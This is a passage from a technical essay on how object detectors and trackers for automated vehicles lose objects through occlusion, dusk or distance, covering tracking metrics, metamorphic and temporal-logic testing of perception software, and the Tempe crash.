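A gradual change produces this kind of dependence almost by definition. In the earlier example, a car takes 64 frames to drift across one cell of the sampling grid. If its score stays below the confidence threshold for a tenth of that cycle, the detector misses it in about six consecutive frames, which is enough to delete the track. When dusk or fog slowly pushes the score well below the threshold, the detector misses the car in every frame.

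Data on how long detectors take to find new objects support the same conclusion. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, compared measured delays with those expected if a detector had the same chance of finding any object in any frame. Under this assumption, the detector Faster R-CNN would miss 0.4% of objects for more than 100 frames, but the measured share was 3.6%. For R-FCN, the predicted share was 5.3% and the measured share was 10.2%.

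Some of this excess probably comes from differences between objects. A few objects that are hard to detect throughout the clip produce long delays even when the misses on each of them are independent. The most delayed examples that Mao and colleagues show are very low in resolution, cut off by the picture's edge or largely hidden. A tracker loses such objects whether or not the misses are independent, and an object can gradually become this hard to detect by shrinking or passing behind something.

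### What occlusion does to a track

Occlusion usually starts and ends gradually. In the next example, the vehicle is waiting at a junction while a cyclist 50 m away rides across from left to right at 3 m/s. The cyclist is 36 pixels wide in the image and moves 3 pixels per frame. A parked van 60 pixels wide stands between the vehicle and the cyclist's path.

A cyclist moving right across the image at 3 pixels per frame starts to pass behind a van. As the front wheel disappears, the right edge of the visible part stays at the edge of the van while the left edge keeps moving, so the centre of the visible part moves by only 1.5 pixels per frame. If the detector draws its box around the visible part and the tracker follows these boxes closely, the estimated speed falls to half the true speed.

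The narrowing box also causes a problem for trackers that store its width and how fast the width is changing. If the detector loses the cyclist at the halfway point, when 18 pixels are still visible, such a tracker would shrink the box to nothing within six frames if it continued the trend. Yang and colleagues list this change in box size as a cause of lost identities. Some trackers therefore freeze the height, or both the height and the width, of a track that has no match. In Yang and colleagues' tests, freezing the height raised the tracking score HOTA, explained below, from 57.6 to 58.1 on dance videos and made almost no difference on two sets of pedestrian videos.

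Freezing the track's size does not correct its speed. The detector finds the cyclist again 20 frames after the last detection, when half of the bicycle has emerged on the far side of the van. By then, a track with a frozen width and half the true speed has moved 30 pixels, and its box is 30 pixels short of the new detection. The boxes do not overlap, so the tracker starts a new track. A prediction with the full width and the correct speed would have had an IoU of 0.5 with the visible half.

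#### Keeping or deleting the track

If the tracker deletes tracks at the fifth miss and confirms them at the third hit, the cyclist is missing from its output for 17 frames, or 0.85 seconds. The van hides the cyclist for most of that time, but a human driver would remember that someone had just ridden behind it.

Keeping the track for longer has risks too. If the cyclist stops behind the van, a track that continues at 3 m/s for two seconds ends up 6 m from the real position. The vehicle may brake for empty road, or the planner may treat the cyclist as having already crossed. The tracker can also match the leftover track to somebody else who appears near the predicted position, and assign them the wrong identity and speed.

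Bewley and colleagues chose to delete tracks quickly because constant speed is a poor model of how people move. They also left occlusion out of the design because, they said, it occurs very rarely. That is hard to accept for a street lined with parked vehicles. Their tracker does handle the simple case where one person passes in front of another and, as often happens, the detector finds only the person in front. The detected box is usually closer in size to the front person's track, so the other track stays unmatched instead of following the wrong person. The tracker can't use this size difference when one car passes in front of another of the same size.

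Some trackers also recognise a returning object by comparing its appearance with a stored description. A common method updates this description in each frame by keeping 90% of the old values and adding 10% of the new ones. The description is not updated while the object is hidden, so an object that disappears in sunlight and comes back in shadow may no longer match it.

#### When dusk or distance is added

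A slow loss of light can turn a harmless occlusion into a lost track. In this example, the detector's score falls in proportion to how much of the cyclist is hidden, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. The obstacle is now a tree trunk 9 pixels wide, which hides at most a quarter of the cyclist.

In daylight, the cyclist scores 0.8 when fully visible and 0.6 behind the trunk, and the detector detects the cyclist in every frame. At dusk, the same cyclist scores 0.6 when fully visible. Behind the trunk, the score falls to 0.45 and is below the threshold for ten frames in a row. These are detector B's ten misses, and the cyclist disappears from the tracker's output for eight frames.

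Distance has a similar effect. At 100 m the cyclist is only 18 pixels wide, while the trunk still takes up 9. Even in daylight the score falls to 0.4, and the detector misses nine consecutive frames. A smaller box also makes matching harder. If the prediction is off by 9 pixels, a 36-pixel-wide box still has an IoU of 0.6 with the detection, but an 18-pixel-wide box has only 0.33.

These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real scores do not fall in exact proportion to the hidden area. Still, they suggest that tests would miss this failure if they covered occlusion only in daylight and darkness only with unobstructed objects.

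### Counting broken tracks

Fragmentation is the number of times a missed detection interrupts a track. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) defines an identity switch as a correct detection whose predicted identity number differs from that of the previous correct detection of the same object.

This count compares each identity an object is given only with the one before it. If a car's identity changes mid-clip and later changes back, that counts as two switches, but if the car keeps the new identity to the end, that counts as one. The count also doesn't include cases where an identity moves from one real object to another, unless the second object was detected earlier under a different identity.

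Older overall scores give identity switches little weight. MOTA, for many years the most common one, combines misses, false alarms and identity switches, and misses usually affect it most. On the benchmark that Bewley and colleagues used, SORT had the highest MOTA of the five trackers that process video as it arrives, even though it had the most identity switches (1,001, against 464 to 684 for the other four).

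Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA) gives detection and identity equal weight. Its detection part compares correct detections (TP) with misses (FN) and false alarms (FP):

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

For the identity part, each correct detection c gets a score of its own:

A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

TPA is the number of frames in which the same predicted track is correctly on the same real object. FNA counts the object's other frames, in which it had a different identity or none, and FPA counts the track's other frames, in which it was on something else. AssA is the average of A(c) over all correct detections. At one IoU limit, the score is:

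HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

The final score is the average of this over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, according to *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking systems.

In the example with detector B, the old track covers 44 frames, the new one covers 48, and the car has no track for eight. If the boxes are perfectly placed, DetA is 0.92. Each detection has an A(c) of 0.44 in the old track and 0.48 in the new one, so AssA is 0.46 and HOTA is 0.65. The next table compares this with other outcomes for the same car.

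| Outcome | Frames without the car | Fragmentations | Identity switches | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered misses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Block in frames 41–50, old identity restored | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Block in frames 41–50, new identity | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Block in frames 6–15, new identity | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

Most of the loss comes from the new identity, not the eight missing frames. The score also depends on when the break occurs, because an early break leaves one long track and a break in the middle leaves two short ones. However, a vehicle approaching the car is absent for the same length of time in all three cases. HOTA is a good measure of whether a tracker keeps identities apart, but an engineer who needs to know how long an object was absent should count the missing frames.

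### Late first detection

An object can also be missing because the detector has not found it yet. *CaTDet* (2018), a paper on efficient video detection, defines delay as the number of frames from an object's first appearance to its first detection. A detector that reports boxes everywhere would have no delay, so *CaTDet* compares detectors at the same precision.

Mao and colleagues found a flaw in this comparison. If a detector becomes more confident about an object in later frames, its precision rises, and the tester can lower the confidence threshold. In their small example, this cuts the delay from two frames to zero, even though the early detections are the same. They therefore compare detectors at fixed ratios of false alarms to real objects, because correct detections do not affect these ratios.

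They then convert the mean delay D at each ratio into a chance of detection per frame, p = 1/(D + 1), and average p over six ratios from 0.1 to 3.2. The average delay is:

AD = 1/(mean of p) − 1

Delays of more than 30 frames count as 30. If the mean delay is 4 frames at one ratio and 9 at another, the values of p are 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.15, which gives an average delay of 5.7 frames, compared with an ordinary average of 6.5. The formula gives more weight to short delays because the difference between no delay and one frame matters more than the difference between 14 frames and 15.

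Late detection hardly lowers mean average precision (mAP). When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object from the output of R-FCN, mAP fell from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. A method that combines several frames raised mAP from 0.642 to 0.675 but lengthened the average delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames, because its confidence in a new object built up slowly.

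Small objects took longest to detect. Three versions of Faster R-CNN, which searched for different box sizes, had average delays of 11 to 14 frames for objects less than 40 pixels across, compared with about 6 frames for objects of at least 100 pixels. Adding a smaller box size reduced the delay for small objects from 13.5 to 11.3 frames and left mAP almost unchanged. The delay for small objects matters when a car is approaching, because it appears smallest when it first comes into view.

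The videos show animals and boats as well as cars, so the exact delays do not apply to driving. The delays are also measured only up to the first detection, whereas the planner has to wait for a confirmed track. At 20 frames a second, a delay of 9 frames plus 2 more for confirmation lasts 0.55 seconds, in which a vehicle closing at 20 m/s covers 11 m.

For an object that approaches from far away, the detection delay also depends on when the annotators decided it had appeared. A detection distance in metres, such as the Perception Characteristics Distance, avoids this problem. Delay in frames suits objects that come into view suddenly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

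### Trackers under controlled dropout

A tester can separate the tracker's faults from the detector's by giving several trackers the same detections, degraded by a known amount. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, did this with pedestrian data from a robot on a university campus. They compared six open-source trackers with one of their own, PedRefTrack. As a reference, they used a version of PedRefTrack that receives each pedestrian's true identity and movement but keeps the same rules for confirming and deleting tracks.

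The controlled test adds two kinds of error to the true boxes. Dropout removes all detections of a person for a continuous period. Box instability switches each person's box at random between several fixed errors in position, direction and size, and adds a little new noise in every frame.

| Setting | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per frame that a dropout begins | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
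| Length of a dropout | 0.05–0.5 s | 0.05–1 s | 0.05–2 s |
| Chance per frame of switching to another box error | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Typical size of the fixed position error | 3 cm | 6 cm | 10 cm |
| Typical size of the fixed error in length, width and height | 3% | 5% | 8% |

Under mild errors, all the trackers scored below the reference in HOTA by a similar amount. As the errors grew, their scores diverged considerably. The gap to the reference grew least for PedRefTrack and a tracker called Fast-Poly, and kept widening for the other five. A ranking of trackers on clean detections may therefore be a poor guide to which one works best with a failing detector.

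The test combined dropout and box instability at matching levels, so the result does not show which did more damage. The dropouts also start abruptly, without the fading that precedes a real occlusion, and the severity stays constant within a test.

With detections from a real lidar detector, the seven trackers reached HOTA scores between 24.3% and 29.7%, and the reference reached 33.3%. The trackers differed far more in how well they followed people through gaps in detection. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados counted how often a tracker still reported the right person in the right place after one second without detections. SimpleTrack did so in 45.4% of cases and PedRefTrack in 37.0%, while the other five stayed below 1%. CBMOT was one of those five, although its HOTA was almost the same as SimpleTrack's (26.51% against 26.53%).

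CBMOT and two other trackers often recovered a person's old identity after a gap, even though they had reported no valid position during it. After half-second gaps, they recovered the identity in 60% to 79% of cases but had maintained a valid position in only about 0.2%. These trackers keep a hidden record for later matching. This preserves the track's history, but the planner still has no valid position for the person during the gap.

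How the trackers were tuned may have contributed. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados chose the settings that gave the highest HOTA, and where a tracker allowed it, they lengthened its predictions only until HOTA began to fall. A wrong prediction counts as a false alarm, so this tuning favours settings that stop tracking people early. For a vehicle, a few false alarms may be better than losing track of someone.

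Fast-Poly confirmed tracks sooner than PedRefTrack but had slightly lower precision (39.8% against 41.3%). Within 0.2 seconds of the first detection, Fast-Poly had stable tracks for 45.0% of the people and PedRefTrack for 29.4%. By 0.4 seconds the two shares were level. All these results come from lidar and from people walking close to a slow robot, so a camera tracker on a road would have different rates.

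### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vehicle's system detected her for more than five seconds but still lost information it needed about her.

The vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. After that, the classes came from the lidar:

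| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the test vehicle |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
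| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, which was the series of places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane would normally be predicted to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the history. An object of class "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary.

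Each time the system changed the woman's class, it therefore lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. The effect resembled repeated track loss, although the sensors never stopped detecting her for long. A test that only checked detection frame by frame would not have revealed the problem, because it would have recorded an object in the right place.

A steady label alone would not have been enough. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before the impact, the class remained "bicycle" and the software had a short tracking history, but it still predicted travel along the left lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. If it had continuously classified her as one, it could have predicted a crossing path from her observed speed.

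The vehicle was 74 m from the woman 3.9 seconds before the impact. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the vehicle was about 22 m away. Stopping at the maximum deceleration the software allowed, 7 m/s², would have taken about 27 m. The software then held back its braking for one second, as designed, to check for a false alarm. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

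The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, not the changes of class. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the software's failure to classify the woman and predict her path.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran the simulation itself. The result doesn't show how much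 keeping the earlier positions contributed, because the new version contained many other changes.

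## How errors are found without labelled video

Investigators could trace the errors before the Tempe crash because they knew who had been on the road and where she was going. Nobody has recorded this information for most video. A vehicle with six cameras running at 20 frames a second records 432,000 pictures an hour, and people would have to draw a box around every object in them to score a detector. Digitally altered video doesn't come with labels either. If the original has boxes, the tester can move them with the same formulas that move the pixels, but most footage has none.

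Software testers call it the oracle problem when they can run a program but have no practical way of knowing the right answer. They can instead look for answers that contradict each other.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule stating how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that finds shortest routes. Checking a single answer on a large map takes a lot of work, but the shortest distance from A to B can never exceed the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. If the program gives 10 km from A to B, 4 km from A to C and 5 km from C to B, the tester can tell, without knowing any of the true distances, that at least one answer is wrong.

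When the picture shifts, a detector should assign an object the same class (invariance) and move its box with the object (equivariance). If the picture shifts 12 pixels to the right, a box spanning x = 400 to 450 should span 412 to 462.

| Change to the picture | Class | Box that spanned x = 400 to 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Darker or brighter | Stays the same | 400 to 450 |
| Shifted 12 pixels to the right | Stays the same | 412 to 462 |
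| Enlarged 1.1 times around x = 500 | Stays the same | 390 to 445 |

A real detector's boxes wobble by a pixel or so, and the tester has to allow for that, but the usual IoU limit of 0.5 is too loose. If the picture moves 12 pixels and a box 50 pixels across stays where it was, the old and expected boxes still share 38 of the 62 pixels they span together. That gives an IoU of 0.61, so a detector that ignored the shift would pass. Comparing the box's movement directly with the expected 12 pixels is a better test.

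In a ramp, the tester can compare the detector's output on each altered frame with its output on the original, as with the DRIVE-C clips. The original doesn't get darker as the ramp progresses, so the comparison also reveals a slow loss of detections. But it doesn't reveal a pedestrian the detector misses in both versions.

### DeepTest and legitimate changes

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) brought metamorphic relations to driving software with *DeepTest*. They tested networks that convert camera pictures directly into a steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1 that represents 25° in either direction. The simplest relation would require the same angle before and after a change to the picture. But a car can safely steer slightly differently, so this would flag many harmless differences. They used a looser relation:

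(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θₜ is the network's angle for the altered picture and θ̂ is the human-supplied angle for the original. MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures, and the tester chooses the tolerance λ.

This relation does need labels, since θ̂ comes from a person, but steering labels are easy to collect because a car can record them while someone drives. The tolerance can also be very wide. Tian and colleagues give an MSE of 0.06 for a network called Chauffeur, so with λ = 5 the permitted difference is √0.3, or about 0.55, which corresponds to almost 14°.

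Some violations are legitimate changes in behaviour. After a 30° rotation, for example, nobody can tell the right steering angle without looking at the picture. Tian and colleagues therefore counted violations only for image changes that kept the network's average error close to its error on the original images. This filter excludes extreme rotations, but it also excludes any image change that the network handles badly on average, which may include the most serious failures.

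With the filter set to 0.03, the number of violations across three networks fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Of the 330, brightness changes accounted for 144, shifts for 56 and zooms for only 10. The count for zooms may be low just because the filter discarded most of them, as even the smallest enlarged the picture by a factor of 1.5.

Tian and colleagues checked the 330 cases by hand and judged 27 to be false alarms. In one, the image had been shifted by 50 pixels in both directions. An image shifted sideways looks much like the view from a car that has turned slightly, so a steering network may be right to steer back. Object detectors do not have this problem, because the correct position of a bounding box after a shift is known.

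### The Apollo tests

Later tests applied metamorphic relations to the object detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. *In-place metamorphic testing and exploration* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) treats each frame of an unaltered video as a test case and checks relations between frames. One such relation would be that a car detected in frames 1 and 3 should also be detected in frame 2.

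This method revealed previously unknown failures in Apollo's camera software, including missed objects and incorrect detections. Because it doesn't produce altered images, it can run while the vehicle is driving and avoids the blur and artificial edges that come with digital changes. However, the tester can't control the changes between two frames or say how much the brightness or scale changed.

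In *Metamorphic testing harness for the Baidu Apollo perception-camera module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) brightened one region of the pictures and found that Apollo's detections became inconsistent, both in single pictures and in sequences. Zhang's doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, *Validating Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes the test in more detail.

Zhang divided each picture in two with a straight horizontal or vertical boundary, then brightened the part that did not contain the objects Apollo had already found. Under one relation, this brightening should not change the detected objects. Under the other, enlarging the brightened part should not change them either, as long as it does not touch the objects' boxes. Zhang tested more than 2,000 pictures, with 20 ways of dividing them and ten levels of brightness. The detector was a YOLO model that Apollo used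 before version 7.0.

Most violations occurred when the boundary of the brightened part was close to an object. In one case, Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian. The worst layouts brightened the top 61% to 65% of the picture, and most of these violated the relation in over 40% of cases.

All ten brightness levels caused similar numbers of violations. If the extra light were the cause, stronger brightening should cause more of them. The artificial edge between the two parts of the picture may therefore matter more than the brightness. Low sun or a tunnel exit rarely produces such a straight edge.

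Zhang also found that moving the boundary even closer to a missed object could bring the detection back, and took this as support for the assumption that pixels outside an object's box should not affect its detection. The assumption probably does not describe how the network behaves, because nothing inside the box had changed, so the pixels outside it must have affected the detection. It is still a sensible requirement, because a pedestrian is still there when the sky gets brighter.

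#### Seven frames of Apollo video

For the test on sequences, Zhang counted the objects Apollo detected in each frame, with and without brightening. The thesis gives this example from a one-second recording:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the original | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Objects after brightening | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Zhang treats frames 1 to 4 as violations. Apollo drops an object that it has not detected for three frames in a row, but the counts do not show whether that would happen here. In frame 3 of the brightened version, the detector reports one object too many, and the objects missing in frames 1, 2 and 4 may be different ones. Equal counts can also hide an error if the detector misses a car and reports a false object in the same frame.

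Zhang did not count frames 5 to 7 because the detections in the original had become unstable. The number of objects fell from four to two in a single frame, and two frames later it was five. Leaving these frames out makes sense for isolating the effect of brightening, but they are the most striking part of the example for anyone interested in stability, and an in-place check would examine them first.

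The test brightened frames in a sequence, but Zhang does not describe raising the brightness from one frame to the next.

### How the threshold changes the count

Liu and colleagues tested 75 metamorphic relations on three older steering models, Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn. They altered 5,615 pictures from a single front camera, for instance by adding a vehicle, rain or darkness, and checked how the steering angle responded. When the angle should stay the same, they calculate half the difference between two steering angles and count any value above a chosen threshold as a violation.

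For Chauffeur, the average violation rate over all relations depended heavily on that threshold. For relations under which the steering should stay the same, the second column of the table gives each threshold in degrees, assuming the scale that Tian and colleagues describe for the same driving challenge.

| Threshold | Difference in steering angle | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | More than 0.5° | 37.8% |
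| 0.02 | More than 1° | 22.0% |
| 0.05 | More than 2.5° | 7.3% |
| 0.2 | More than 10° | 0.4% |

The failure rate varies almost a hundredfold between rows, even though the model and the pictures are the same. A failure count is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and two systems can be compared only at the same threshold. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 as their default because an earlier study had found that it was a fair compromise between sensitivity and reliability.

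A threshold based on the vehicle's movement would be easier to defend. If a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m drives at 20 m/s and its front wheels point 1° off course for a full second, it ends up about 1.3 m to the side. The same error in a single frame has far less effect, but counting violations frame by frame treats the two cases alike.

#### Brightness and darkness levels

For brightness and darkness, Liu and colleagues compared a picture altered at level 0.2 with the same picture altered at each of four other levels. The table gives the violation rates at the default threshold, in the order the researchers list them.

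| Model | Brightness levels | Darkness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 2.5%, 6.7%, 13.4%, 23.4% | 2.3%, 3.1%, 4.2%, 45.2% |
| Autumn | 10.2%, 1.7%, 2.9%, 15.3% | 5.9%, 9.2%, 19.3%, 45.1% |
| Rambo | 0.6%, 3.0%, 5.5%, 8.6% | 1.1%, 8.9%, 29.6%, 58.7% |

They conclude that all three models are more sensitive to darkness than to brightness. But without the last level of each series, Chauffeur's average rate is 3.2% for darkness and 7.5% for brightness, which reverses the conclusion for that model.

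The last darkness level seems to be a completely black picture, from which nobody could steer. Either a violation or a pass at that level is therefore weak evidence about the model. A network that steers straight ahead when given a black picture will pass on any straight road, because its output will match its earlier one.

The published definitions are also inconsistent. The table of relations pairs brightness and darkness with a formula meant for cases in which the steering should change. This is probably a mistake, since violations generally rise as the pictures get darker, but it makes the counts harder to reproduce.

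The test compares brightness levels on individual pictures rather than increasing brightness gradually in a video, which could matter for Rambo. According to Tian and colleagues, Rambo's input is the difference between three consecutive pictures. Adding the same amount of brightness to all three leaves that difference unchanged, except where pixel values are clipped. A ramp that brightens every pixel by 2 more in each new frame would change it everywhere. Rambo's low violation rates for brightness may therefore not carry over to gradual changes.

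### Rules that cover several frames

Some rules involve more than two frames, such as the rule that an object must keep its class for as long as it is visible. Temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules so that a program can check them. It adds terms like "always" and "within the next five frames" to ordinary logic.

Researchers developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for perception. Its rules can refer to all the objects in a frame and, according to *PerceMon* (2021), to their track numbers, classes and confidence scores. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues (2019) used TQTL to compare the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet. They argue that it gives useful information even without ground truth.

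Skysong Innovations, which markets inventions from Arizona State University, gives an example of such a rule. If a detector labels a cyclist with a probability above 70%, that probability must not fall below 60% in the next five frames. For every cyclist k and every frame t, a program checks:

if p(k, t) > 0.7, then p(k, t + i) ≥ 0.6 for i = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

Suppose the score starts at 0.72 and falls by 0.03 per frame. After five frames it is 0.57, which violates the rule. If it falls by 0.02 per frame, it is still 0.62 after five frames, which does not. The score in the second frame is 0.70, which is not above 0.7, so the rule does not apply from that frame on, and the score can keep falling to zero without a violation. The rule works for sudden drops, but a tester would have to add a limit over a longer period to find gradual ones.

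#### Putting a requirement into exact terms

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) starts from the rule that a new object must receive a class within one second, "after which the object does not change class until it disappears". In the paper's example from the KITTI driving data, SqueezeDet violates this rule by labelling someone a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the next.

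The sentence can also be read as giving the class a full second to settle, so a developer might argue that the change 0.08 seconds into the clip is allowed. Writing the rule as a formula means choosing one reading, which is useful when a carmaker and its perception software supplier have to agree on what the rule requires. On the lenient reading, the rule would have allowed the first change of class before the Tempe crash and flagged the second, 4.2 seconds before the impact.

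If the rule is too strict, the tester can require the right class in four out of five frames instead. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also extended TQTL with rules about space, so a program can check that an object does not jump across the picture between frames, or that every 3D box contains at least one lidar point. They ran the checks on recorded data and also found inconsistent human labels in public driving datasets.

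### Flicker assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposes model assertions, short functions in ordinary code that examine a model's inputs and outputs and return a score when something looks wrong. The paper's flicker assertion reports an error if an object appears or disappears more than once within T seconds, for example if it appears, disappears and appears again.

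The choice of T determines which gaps the assertion reports. Detector A has ten isolated misses, and detector B has one half-second gap. With T = 0.4 seconds, the assertion reports all of A's misses but not B's gap. With T = 0.6 seconds, it reports both. With T = 1 second, it would also report the cyclist whom the van hid for 19 frames, although nothing was wrong with the detector. No value of T lets the assertion distinguish a detector failure from an occlusion of the same length.

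Kang and colleagues tried the assertion on night-time street video, using a detector trained on still images. They checked 50 randomly chosen alarms by hand and found a real detector error in 96% of them. In the rest, the mistake came from the code that links boxes from frame to frame. This check doesn't measure how many errors the assertion missed.

Checking for low confidence scores would not have found the same errors, because the detector gave some of the errors that the assertions found very high scores, up to the 94th percentile of all boxes. In flicker the box is missing, so its score was taken to be the average confidence of the boxes in the surrounding frames.

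The flicker assertion could not be tested on the nuScenes driving data, because at two frames a second an object can vanish and return between frames unnoticed. The 96% figure therefore comes from street video rather than video from a moving vehicle, where the whole picture moves and boxes are harder to link from one frame to the next.

### Disagreement over time and between cameras

*Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a program that looks specifically for missed cars. A tracker follows each detected car into the next frame. If no detection in that frame overlaps the tracked box with an IoU of at least 0.5, the program records a possible miss.

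The other check compares the two pictures from a stereo camera. An object appears further to the right in the left picture, by an amount that depends on its distance:

shift = f × B / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and Z is the distance to the object. With f = 1,000, lenses 0.5 m apart and a car 50 m away, the shift is 10 pixels. A car that spans x = 400 to 436 in the right picture should span 410 to 446 in the left one. If the detector finds nothing there, it may have missed the car.

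Many of these candidates are not real misses. The tracker may have drifted, the estimated shift may be wrong, or something may hide the car from only one lens. Another program therefore sorts the candidates, using features such as each box's position, size and overlap with other boxes. It learned from video game footage, where the game supplies the labels. The table shows the average precision of the candidates on real KITTI video, before and after sorting.

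| Detector | Over time, before → after | Between cameras, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 → 0.87 | 0.59 → 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 → 0.92 | 0.54 → 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.88 |

For RRC, the most accurate of the three detectors, the program reported 1,335 missed cars from the comparison over time and 1,509 from the comparison between cameras. Only 493 were in both groups, so running both checks is worthwhile if the vehicle has a stereo camera.

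The method can also show where errors happen. On unlabelled recordings from Oxford, the estimated error rate at several junctions was about twice that at similar-looking junctions. A development team could send test vehicles back to those places. However, the estimates cover only missed cars, and no one checked the Oxford results against ground truth.

### Consistent errors and real changes

A check for contradictions passes any error that is consistent, such as a van labelled as a truck in every frame. *Failing to Learn* acknowledges the same limit for objects that the detector never finds. The methods differ more in how they deal with errors that begin partway through a clip:

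| What happens | Altered frame compared with original | Flicker assertion | Left picture compared with right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector never finds the car | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The detector loses the car for good as the tester darkens the video | Finds the error | Passes | Passes if both pictures lose the car |
| The detector loses the car for three frames of unaltered video | Passes if the altered frames lose it too | Finds the error | Passes if both pictures lose the car |
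| A cyclist rides behind a van and reappears | Passes | Raises a false alarm if T is long enough | Usually passes |

A gradual change typically makes the model lose an object once and never detect it again. A flicker assertion, which flags objects that disappear and then reappear, misses this error because objects also disappear when they leave the picture. Comparing the model's detections in each altered frame with those in the original finds the error, but this is not possible with footage of real dusk, which has no brighter original.

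Alarms can also come from a mistake in the test. In another Apollo experiment, Zhang calculated the distance to a vehicle ahead from recorded positions and expected it to match the distance that Apollo displayed. The calculated distance kept growing even though the two vehicles were travelling at the same speed. Apollo was working correctly, but two of its modules record positions at different rates, and the calculation had paired positions from different moments.

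False alarms become a bigger problem when real errors are rare. Suppose a rule finds 90% of the tracks that flicker and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of those that don't. About 90% of its alarms are right if one track in 100 flickers, but only about 8% are right if one in 10,000 does. In *Failing to Learn*, the candidate errors found by comparison over time became more reliable with better detectors. This is probably because better detectors produce fewer false detections, which also cause alarms when they appear in one picture and not the next.

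People still have to check some of the unflagged video to estimate how many errors the rules miss. If they check 300 randomly chosen frames and find no missed object, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged frames contain one. The frames should come from many different drives, because neighbouring frames tend to share the same errors. Sampling frames rather than tracks is also important, because an object the detector never found has no track.

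## What unstable perception does to driving

A rule that flags a flickering detection does not show whether the flicker would have changed how the vehicle drove. Many perception errors have no effect because they involve an object far from the vehicle's path or end before the planner has to account for that object, but others occur just when the vehicle has to brake.

### When an error changes what the vehicle does

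Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary car, and the car disappears from the tracker's output for eight frames, as it did with detector B. The vehicle keeps its speed during the gap and covers 8 m. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/(2d), so the cost of the gap depends on when it occurs:

| Distance when the car disappears | Braking needed before the gap | Braking needed after the gap |
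|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.0 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 4.0 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 30 m | 6.7 m/s² | 9.1 m/s² |

The detection gap hardly matters at 100 m. At 50 m the vehicle has to brake harder, and at 30 m it cannot stop in time, because tyres on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75 can slow it by at most about 7.4 m/s². Recall and fragment error would be the same for all three gaps.

A false object that appears for a few frames can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. The planner can wait for several consistent frames before it brakes, but the vehicle loses stopping distance while it waits, as happened in the second before the Tempe crash.

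In an end-to-end network that outputs only steering, the instability directly affects the steering command. The steering motor and the car's inertia absorb most of a single-frame error, but not an error that lasts a second or more.

### Why component scores and drives disagree

In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs steer the vehicle and so affect its next inputs. A test on recorded video has no such feedback, because the next frame is the same whatever the network outputs.

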